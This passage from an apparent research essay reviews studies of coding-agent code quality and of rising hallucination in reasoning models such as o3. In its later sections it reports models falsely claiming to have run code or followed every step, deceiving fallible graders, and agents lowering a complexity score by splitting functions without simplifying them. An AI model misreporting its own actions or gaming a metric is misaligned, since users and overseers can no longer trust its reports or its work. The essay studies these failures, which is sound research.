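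METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as brittle or unreadable code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

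Code quality problems were about as common in patches that failed the tests as in patches that passed. This is weak evidence because there were so few patches, but we would expect it if passing tests and writing tidy code were largely separate skills. However, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses the first of these problems. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not reveal who had written each patch, and it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because the agents had not been asked to write any.

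To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, merge rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so it depends heavily on the project or the maintainer.

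The maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Only the last reason is clearly about maintainability. The news site The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors, which the tests should have caught. METR's 24-point gap therefore reflects both poor code quality and the weak tests discussed in the previous section, and attributing all of it to poor maintainability would overstate that problem.

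The mix of reasons for failing review also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of its additional passes failed review because of poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Models with similar test scores can evidently differ in code quality.

METR does not claim that the agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

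### Do later changes fail more often?

Two groups tested the third measure by giving the same agent the same task on top of either human-written or agent-written code, and they reached different conclusions.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a test called CodeThread from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests that the original code had passed and did not already solve the benchmark's issue. An agent then tried to solve that issue twice, once with the human functions and once with the rewritten ones.

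The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
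| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so one task moves the result by about six points, and every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is the size of a single task. The overall pattern is firmer because it draws on 454 cases, across all models and benchmarks, in which the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. Human code was the successful starting point in 64.3% of these cases, compared with the half or so we would expect if authorship made no difference.

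Patel and colleagues found that the clearest predictor of these failures in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. The postage function that charges nothing for an unknown country has this kind of fault. When the agent's version had changed this behaviour, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. The complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict the failures.

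In a similar case from METR's 2025 study, a developer and an agent each wrote a function to extract part of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version starts with three checks, absent from the developer's, that stop the program if an input has the wrong type. Such checks may be harmless or even sensible, but they change what other code can rely on.

The changed behaviour explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace failures back to it, and the language model attributed about a fifth of the cases they examined to that behaviour. Their statistical model also accounts for little of the variation in which version succeeded.

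Pan, Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a different source in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 of these pairs of attempts.

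Each attempt received two scores. The lenient score measures whether the new change works, and the strict score also requires all tests from earlier changes to pass. The table shows the difference in percentage points when agents built on their own changes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 [−7.2, −4.1] | −14.0 [−16.1, −11.9] |
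| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 [−9.7, −5.6] | −21.9 [−24.5, −19.3] |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 [−4.0, +1.1] | +2.3 [−0.9, +5.5] |

In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing tests from earlier changes, and agents almost never fixed these failures. When the inherited code passed its tests, the disadvantage disappeared or became too small to detect. Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mostly broken behaviour, and that agent code that still passes its earlier tests is as good a base for the next agent as the developers' code.

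### Why the two studies disagree

Inherited test failures can't explain the CodeThread result, because Patel and colleagues discarded any rewritten code that failed the existing tests. The comparable result is therefore in the last row of the SWE-Maintain table, where Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage. Several design differences could explain the contrast.

One difference between CodeThread and SWE-Maintain is how much of the code the agent has written. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites entire functions, and the next task has to change the same part of the program. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' versions of the changes had a median length of 17 lines, so most of the code is still human-written even after the agent's earlier changes. About 39% of the later tasks don't touch any file that the developers had changed earlier in the sequence. Faults in the agent's style therefore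 have less opportunity to do harm in SWE-Maintain than in CodeThread.

Patel and colleagues found the largest average gap, 8.2 points, on tasks that reorganise existing code, and the smallest, 4.1 points, on bug fixes. SWE-Maintain consists mostly of small fixes and additions to small projects, and CodeThread would also predict a modest effect there.

The tests may also favour human code more strongly in CodeThread than in Pan and colleagues' study. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. If the original function raises a different type of error from the agent's version, a later test may fail the agent's code even though neither choice is better. Pan and colleagues also used developers' tests for 192 of their 300 changes, but reviewers confirmed that every test checked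 something the written instructions required. An agent in CodeThread had to reconstruct behaviour that the instructions may never have mentioned.

CodeThread's filter could add to this effect. It removes rewritten code that already solves the next issue, which discards some cases where the agent's version was better than the original. However, Patel and colleagues report that most tasks remained after filtering. When Pan and colleagues removed changes that were already solved, they lost only 10 pairs and their result barely changed, so the filter probably isn't the main explanation.

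The SWE-Maintain and CodeThread results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The lenient score in the last row of the SWE-Maintain table is compatible with a loss of up to 4.0 points, about the size of CodeThread's average loss on bug fixes. The strict score is more favourable to agent code, and the largest loss compatible with it is smaller.

In one case from SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the "xrange" function. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. When later code from the project's history used "xrange" again, the agent's version crashed on a task unrelated to the original fix.

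On this evidence, broken behaviour that nobody repairs is the larger problem when agents make a series of small changes. Code that passes its tests can also be hard to maintain, and this is more likely to be noticeable when agents write whole functions that others must then modify. Neither study measured how hard the code is for people to work with, because agents made all the later changes. Pan and colleagues advise software teams to protect earlier tests rather than review agent code for style, but a team whose programmers have to read the code may need to do both.

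### Five agents in public projects

Benchmarks leave out the people who choose tasks for agents and reject bad results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) instead studied 37,623 GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them and humans wrote the rest. For each merged request, the study examined the next 90 days of changes to the file the request had altered most, including any that reverted (undid) earlier work.

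| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged requests reverted | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Human | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |

Revert rates differ more between Codex and Devin than between either of them and humans. The rates for the other three agents are statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The median pull request from Codex, Devin or a human added no comments to the code, while the other three agents usually added some. Claude Code's additions had the deepest nesting, meaning the most layers of decisions inside other decisions.

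Kraishan concludes that "agent code" isn't a single category, and that none of the five agents created more follow-up work per changed line than humans did. The second conclusion depends heavily on how he measures follow-up work. He divides the number of later commits to one file by the number of lines changed in the whole pull request, so large requests get low figures almost automatically. Claude Code's median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines, and the human median was 5.3. But the same two or three later commits would give a figure near 0.5 for a typical Claude Code request and near 5 for a typical human one.

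The agents were not assigned to tasks at random. A user may give Codex small, well-defined jobs and Devin vaguer ones. The revert rates also cover only code that passed review, and projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but 43% of Copilot's. The comparison with humans is limited too, because much of the agent code comes from projects without a human sample. Kraishan chose human pull requests from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but those projects contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, and his revert rate for Codex alone uses 17,756.

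With these reservations, the field study is a useful check on the benchmarks. In SlopCodeBench, agents build on their own code without supervision, and the code deteriorates. In popular projects, where people choose the tasks and review the results, Kraishan found no comparable increase in reverts across agents within 90 days, though his data would not include damage that takes years to appear.

### Why human code is the wrong baseline for the reward

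Comparing agent code with human code can show that agent code is worse, but not that reinforcement learning caused the difference. None of these studies, including SlopCodeBench and Kraishan's, tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Because RLVR depends on automatic scoring, METR would expect models to do better on work that a program can score than on work it can't. This expectation is reasonable and the low merge rates fit it, but those rates would also fit a model that had never learned a project's conventions.

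In a before-and-after test, both copies of the model would have to use the same software to write their code, since that software can also affect the result. The earlier copy would solve fewer tasks, and probably the easier ones, so researchers would have to compare only tasks that both copies solved. They could then measure erosion, ask maintainers to review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them, and have the same agent make the next change to each copy's code.

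### Asking for better code

The easiest fix is to ask the agent for cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid, and it reduced GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The models could evidently write cleaner code than they did by default, so part of the problem is that their instructions didn't ask for it.

But the prompt improved the initial code more than it slowed the decline, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 also fully passed fewer checkpoints, 18 (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%). GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate did not fall, and GPT-5.4's fell by 1.5 percentage points. These numbers are small, so it is uncertain how much the prompt lowers the pass rate.

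### Complexity feedback during the run

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) repeated the request throughout the work, with measurements attached. Each time the agent changed code, a tool calculated the complexity of the changed functions. The agent then received a list of those above 6 and a request to bring them under the limit. Two of the three researchers work at Nera Software, and the tool was their own.

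Frequent reminders might change an agent's behaviour even without measurements, so the researchers also ran agents that received the same instructions but no complexity list. The table shows the erosion of the final code with reminders alone, and how much that erosion changed when the agent also received the list. In Commit0, the agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification.

| Model | Commit0, reminder only | Change with list | SlopCodeBench, reminder only | Change with list |
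|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

On SlopCodeBench, the list removed nearly all erosion. For Claude Haiku 5.5, most of the improvement came from the reminder, which had already reduced erosion by 0.383. On a third benchmark, in which agents update existing projects, the list had a much smaller effect, and the reduction was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

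These results are less impressive because an agent can lower the erosion score without simplifying the code. If it cuts a long function into pieces, as in the postage example, the score falls to zero. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3% to 46% remained on Commit0. The rest of the improvement may still be useful, since splitting a function can make it easier to read. The total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% on SlopCodeBench, which is a real simplification, but it hardly changed on Commit0 for two of these three models.

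The researchers report no detectable effect on correctness. This is true for each model separately, but the combined results on SlopCodeBench are consistent with a small loss. Agents given both the complexity list and a similar list of untested lines passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests on average, with an interval that just includes zero. If missing runs count as failures, the loss is 4.0 points and the interval excludes zero.

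Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to stay correct for longer as a project grows, but they say they haven't tested this. CodeThread gives some reason to doubt it, since complexity did not predict which functions in that study would cause later failures. Flagging functions whose error handling changed might prevent more trouble than flagging complex ones, though nobody in these studies tried it.

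### Rewarding maintainability in training

Feedback during a run doesn't change the model, so the agent needs it on every run. A developer could instead add code quality to the training reward, using any of the three measures.

Static metrics are the easiest to add, but they would probably teach a model to satisfy the metric. Suppose four outputs all pass their tests, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.2 times one minus the erosion score. The two outputs with the long postage function earn about 1.07 each, and the two with the split version earn 1.2 each. GRPO gives the split versions an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. As with DeepSeek's language reward, even a tiny bonus has a strong effect when every output is correct. On tasks the model already solves reliably, training would push hard towards splitting functions, whether or not that helped.

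Maintainers' decisions cover more of what people want than tests do, but maintainers work far too slowly to review millions of training outputs. A language model could judge the code instead. METR says it is unclear how well such judges can replace automatic checks on messier work, but that if they work well, the gap it measured may not be a lasting barrier. The judges would have to learn from inconsistent examples, because maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. They can also be fooled, for instance by the polished excuse for a special case described in the previous section.

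The reward could instead be higher when a second agent succeeds in extending the model's finished code. This rewards maintainability directly and would catch the free-postage error if the next task exposed it. But it requires at least one more agent run per output, and the signal would be weak. In SWE-Maintain, code that passed its tests was at most a few percentage points worse to build on than the developers' code, so most of the variation in the second agent's success would come from other causes.

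Outcome rewards could address part of this problem. A developer could train on sequences of tasks, keep the agent's code from one task to the next, and require all earlier tests to pass each time. A program would still do the grading, and it would penalise the broken behaviour that caused most of the losses in SWE-Maintain. This training would do less to improve names, documentation or anything else that matters mainly to a human reader.

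## The rise in hallucination reported for some reasoning models

People also ask reasoning models questions unrelated to code or mathematics, such as who founded a company or what a report concluded. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't compare a model before and after that training.

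### Three kinds of hallucination

A model hallucinates when it states something false or unfounded as fact. Suppose a user uploads the minutes of a company meeting and asks for a summary with some background. The model has no tools, so all it can do is write text. Its answer could go wrong in three ways:

- It names the wrong person as the company's founder. This is a false fact about the world, and checking it takes a reliable outside source.
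- It mentions a vote that the minutes don't record. The supplied document doesn't support this claim, so it counts as a hallucination even if the vote really took place.
- It claims to have added up the budget in a spreadsheet. This is a false report of the model's own actions, and checking it takes a record of what the model did.

A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. A model that remembers more founders' names could still invent the spreadsheet.

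### o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers two hallucination tests. PersonQA has questions about publicly available facts on people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand short questions on varied subjects.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
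| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. It says o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. It calls this effect minor on SimpleQA and says the cause needs more research.

Accuracy and hallucination can rise together if a model abstains less. To work out how much of the rise this explains, we need to know the denominator of each rate, and the card is unclear about it. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, which would exclude questions the model declined. Every remaining answer would then be right or wrong, so the two rates should sum to about 1, but for o1 on PersonQA they sum to 0.63. The card also defines accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly, which fits a share of all questions.

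Other OpenAI results favour the second reading. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the SimpleQA accuracy and hallucination rates for each of four models sum to between 91% and 100%. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a small reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking-mini has an accuracy of 0.22 and a hallucination rate of 0.26, compared with 0.24 and 0.75 for o4-mini. OpenAI describes this as a significant improvement in abstention, which makes sense if the new model declined the remaining 52% of questions and o4-mini declined 1%. The reading is still an inference, because a correct answer containing a false detail might, for instance, count towards both rates.

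### How much does answering more often explain?

If both rates are shares of all questions, their sum is the share the model answered. The table shows this calculation for PersonQA and adds results from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card* (both 2025).

| Model | Date of card | Correct | Hallucinated | Answered | Errors as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 21.7% | 14.8% | 36.5% | 41% |
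| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 28% | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| o1 | February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

In the April results, o3 answered 92% of questions and o1 answered 63%. Of the answers o1 gave, 25% were wrong. If o3 had been wrong at the same rate, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions, 7 points more than o1. The actual increase was 17 points, so by this calculation answering more often explains less than half of the rise. The rest comes from a larger share of o3's answers being wrong.

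However, the calculation assumes that the extra questions were no harder than the ones o1 answered, and they probably were harder, since o1 declined them. If o3 matched o1 on the 63 questions in every 100 that o1 answered, then got 12 right and 17 wrong on 29 more, the totals would be exactly those published. The whole rise would come from the 29 extra questions, and o3 would be just as reliable as o1 on the others. We would need results for each question to tell this apart from a real decline in reliability. Either way, a user who can't check the answers receives 12 more correct ones and 17 more false ones per 100 questions.

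The same reading of SimpleQA has o3 answering every question and o1 answering 91%. Errors were 51% of o3's answers and 48% of o1's.

The comparison also depends on which version of o1 is used. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of models already in use, and o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 20% in February and 16% in April. o3's rate is 13 points above the February figure. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 52%, much higher than o3's. However, the o3-mini card lists nearly identical figures under GPT-4o-mini, so it is uncertain which model they describe. GPT-4.5, also not a reasoning model, had high accuracy and a low hallucination rate. PersonQA therefore doesn't show that reasoning models as a group hallucinate more than other models.

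In his blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Simon Willison doubted that the rise in the PersonQA hallucination rate, from 0.16 for o1 to 0.33 for o3, was interesting enough for the dozens of headlines it produced. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The version of the card he quoted didn't yet include SimpleQA, on which the difference was much smaller. His doubt is justified for headlines about reasoning models in general, but the doubled rate matters to someone choosing between o1 and o3 to look up facts about people, even if it doubled only because o3 tries to answer more often.

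### Actions that never happened

Neither test would detect a model that gives the right answer but makes up how it got there. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, looked for this kind of hallucination in more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3, and found that the model claimed to have run code when it had not. In 71 of the transcripts, o3 claimed to have used a laptop. Transluce was looking for false claims, so we can't treat 71 in 1,000 as the rate an ordinary user would see.

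Transluce hypothesizes that outcome-based reinforcement learning contributed to the rise. Suppose a model gives the same correct number in two outputs, but writes "I estimated this" in one and falsely writes "I ran a script" in the other. A program that checks only the number rewards both equally, so false claims could become more common by chance. If a person or another model grades the outputs, the false claim may also make the answer more convincing, and training would then favour it.

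Interconnects' essay *OpenAI's o3* similarly treats the invented actions as a product of over-optimization. It compares them to reasoning traces that are no longer in English, except that the strangeness appears in actions instead of words. It adds that invented actions may be easier to check, because the system that runs a model's tools can confirm what happened.

Halstead and Westover propose a different source within OpenAI's training. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to teach its reasoning models to follow its written rules. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about the rules, then goes through reinforcement learning in which a reward model grades its answers for following them. The reward model isn't shown the reasoning trace. If a user asks for a particular method and the model takes a shortcut, the reward model may therefore give a higher reward for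 falsely claiming to have followed the instructions than for admitting the shortcut.

They noticed the behaviour in o3-mini. They asked it for the result of a short program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427, and told it to carry out every step and then report whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but the model nearly always concluded that it was prime. It often assured the user that it had skipped nothing, particularly when a comment in the program suggested that the number was prime. This fits their explanation, because a false report is more likely to be rewarded when the answer looks right.

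The two researchers also compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version that had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. They ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times on each model. In their table, o1-preview made a false claim in 61 of about 150 responses and o1 in 123 of 150. The percentages in their text, 6.7% and 27%, are much lower than these counts imply. o1 did worse by both sets of figures, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have had other training that o1-preview lacked. They also consider that the model may have been confused about the rules, since a request to check some 2,500 possible factors by hand is absurd.

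The two explanations have different implications for training. If the rise came from a program that grades only the final answer, developers would need to add a check on how the model describes its work. If it came from a reward model that isn't given the trace, they already have such a check, but it rewards the wrong reports. Both could have contributed, and neither Transluce's conversations nor the o1 comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

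OpenAI accepts the general mechanism, writing in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the larger reasoning model in GPT-5, on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The figures below compare the shares of gpt-5-thinking's and o3's responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

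| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These improvements are large, but the tests closely resemble the new training tasks. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the reasoning traces flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. This smaller improvement is probably a better guide to what users would notice. The reduction suggests that reward can influence false reports, but the two models differ in more than the new training tasks.

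### Comparing training pipelines

Any increase in hallucination from reinforcement learning may depend on the training that came before it. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models from three kinds of training pipeline with non-reasoning counterparts. The models were tested on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with TriviaQA's reference passages removed so that models had to answer from memory. Another language model marked the answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, for seven of the pairs.

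| Reasoning model | Counterpart | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | fine-tuning and RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | fine-tuning and RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
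| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuning only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | fine-tuning only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that cold-start fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But they measured hallucination by accuracy, so "I don't know" counted the same as a false answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong before training, then gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 afterward. Its hallucination rate has fallen by 30 points, but by their measure it has become more prone to hallucination because its accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

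Accuracy also falls when a model fails to give an answer. In one reported example of hallucination, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space and gave no valid answer. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point fall on TriviaQA could include many failures like this, which would be a serious fault but a different one from giving false answers.

The choice of baseline also matters. The models trained only with reinforcement learning have the best baselines, because Yao and colleagues compared each one with the model it started from. They compared R1 with V3, a finished assistant that R1 did not start from. For Qwen3-32B, another model in the first group, they compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of writing a trace, not the effect of training.

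DeepSeek's results also contradict the conclusion about reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero had no cold-start stage, yet it scored about 10 points higher on SimpleQA than its base model. R1-Zero is far larger than the three models in the table trained only with reinforcement learning, so size may matter as much as the pipeline. Yao and colleagues did not train any models, and they call for studies that control the data and the number of training steps.

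Researchers looked for causes of the hallucinations in the models' wrong answers. They found that some reasoning traces repeat one mistaken idea in different words, and that some final answers don't match the trace. For example, a distilled model's trace concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the band Red Hot Peppers, but its final answer was Fred Hager. On SimpleQA, 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers contained repetition and 4.6% contained a mismatch, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Most wrong answers showed neither behaviour, so the two explain only a small part of the errors.

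Calibration may matter more. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and correctness grew from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero and shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. A larger gap makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to which answers to distrust.

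They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that models from the incomplete pipelines had partly lost this information. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper, so the table may contain the wrong data. This finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

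R1 recalled more facts than V3, scoring 4.7 points higher on SimpleQA and 2.2 points higher on TriviaQA. These scores don't show whether R1 adds more unsupported claims when it summarises a document. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the question as still under debate for models that went through a complete pipeline.

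### Is the reasoning itself to blame?

Longer reasoning traces give a model more room to make things up, so the reasoning itself could be causing the rise in hallucination, rather than the reward that produced it. The simplest test is to change how much a finished model reasons. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against reference worlds whose true state the researchers know. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off and on 4.8% to 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to between 7.7% and 8.1%. Most of that increase came from questions the benchmark classes as causal, where the rate rose from 19.7% to as much as 27.1%.

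*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more often than non-reasoning models. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but failed substantially more often when asked for its meaning, date or place. This may be because such questions presuppose that the thing exists, and the model reasons from that assumption.

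More reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate on PhantomBench either. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, but it often exceeded the output length limit at medium and high effort, which makes the comparison less reliable. The results on both benchmarks suggest that the length of the reasoning trace is not the main cause. Training could still be a cause, because switching off a model's reasoning does not undo its training.

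The evidence of a loss is more consistent for tasks with images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models that accept images with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. Every reasoning model hallucinated more than its original on five tests of perception. These errors resemble claims that a supplied document doesn't support, since the correct answer is in the image. The paper attributes the decline to the reasoning paradigm rather than model size, because it appeared at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. But that is a narrow range of sizes from one family, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from those of the training data or the longer traces.

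### Did the rise last?

On SimpleQA without web access, the rise in hallucination did not last beyond o3. In OpenAI's GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 0.40, compared with 0.46 for o3 and 0.52 for GPT-4o. Its rate is also below the 0.44 reported for o1 in the April 2025 card. The new model's accuracy was slightly higher than o3's, so the lower rate did not come from abstaining on questions that o3 got right. OpenAI did not include PersonQA, the test where the rise was largest, in the GPT-5 card's hallucination results, so we can't tell whether the rise persisted there.

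The results differ considerably when the models have web access. OpenAI also tested them with browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and published the values in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
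| gpt-5-main (fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The first column here is measured per factual claim, not per question. On that measure, o3 was no worse than GPT-4o. But it made more claims per response, as OpenAI had also noted about PersonQA, which may be why slightly more of its responses contained a major error. gpt-5-thinking made more correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so its improvement can't come from saying less.

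A language model with web access did the grading, and human reviewers agreed with it on individual claims only 75% of the time. OpenAI found that when they disagreed, the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the reviewers did. On two other sets of prompts, which ask for detailed answers or biographies, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. In those tests, o3 fact-checked the answers, including its own.

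Later figures are harder to compare with these. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports incorrect claims at 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of responses with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rate of incorrect claims is about a quarter of the 4.5% in its own card, but the share of responses with a major error is higher than the original 4.8%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grading. In the newer test, GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 was better than either.

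By 2026, OpenAI was also reporting improvements as relative reductions. The Verge reported in May that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts in OpenAI's internal tests. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If earlier models produced the flagged errors, the second comparison favours any newer model, because OpenAI would have chosen conversations in which an older model had made mistakes. We can't tell from either percentage how often the new model still hallucinates, and results from a fast default model are not the best evidence about reasoning models.

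## Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, and rewards that change this

On PersonQA, o3 seems to have answered about 92% of the questions and o1 about 63%. A reward given only for correct answers pushes a model to answer more often, because "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess.

### When guessing pays

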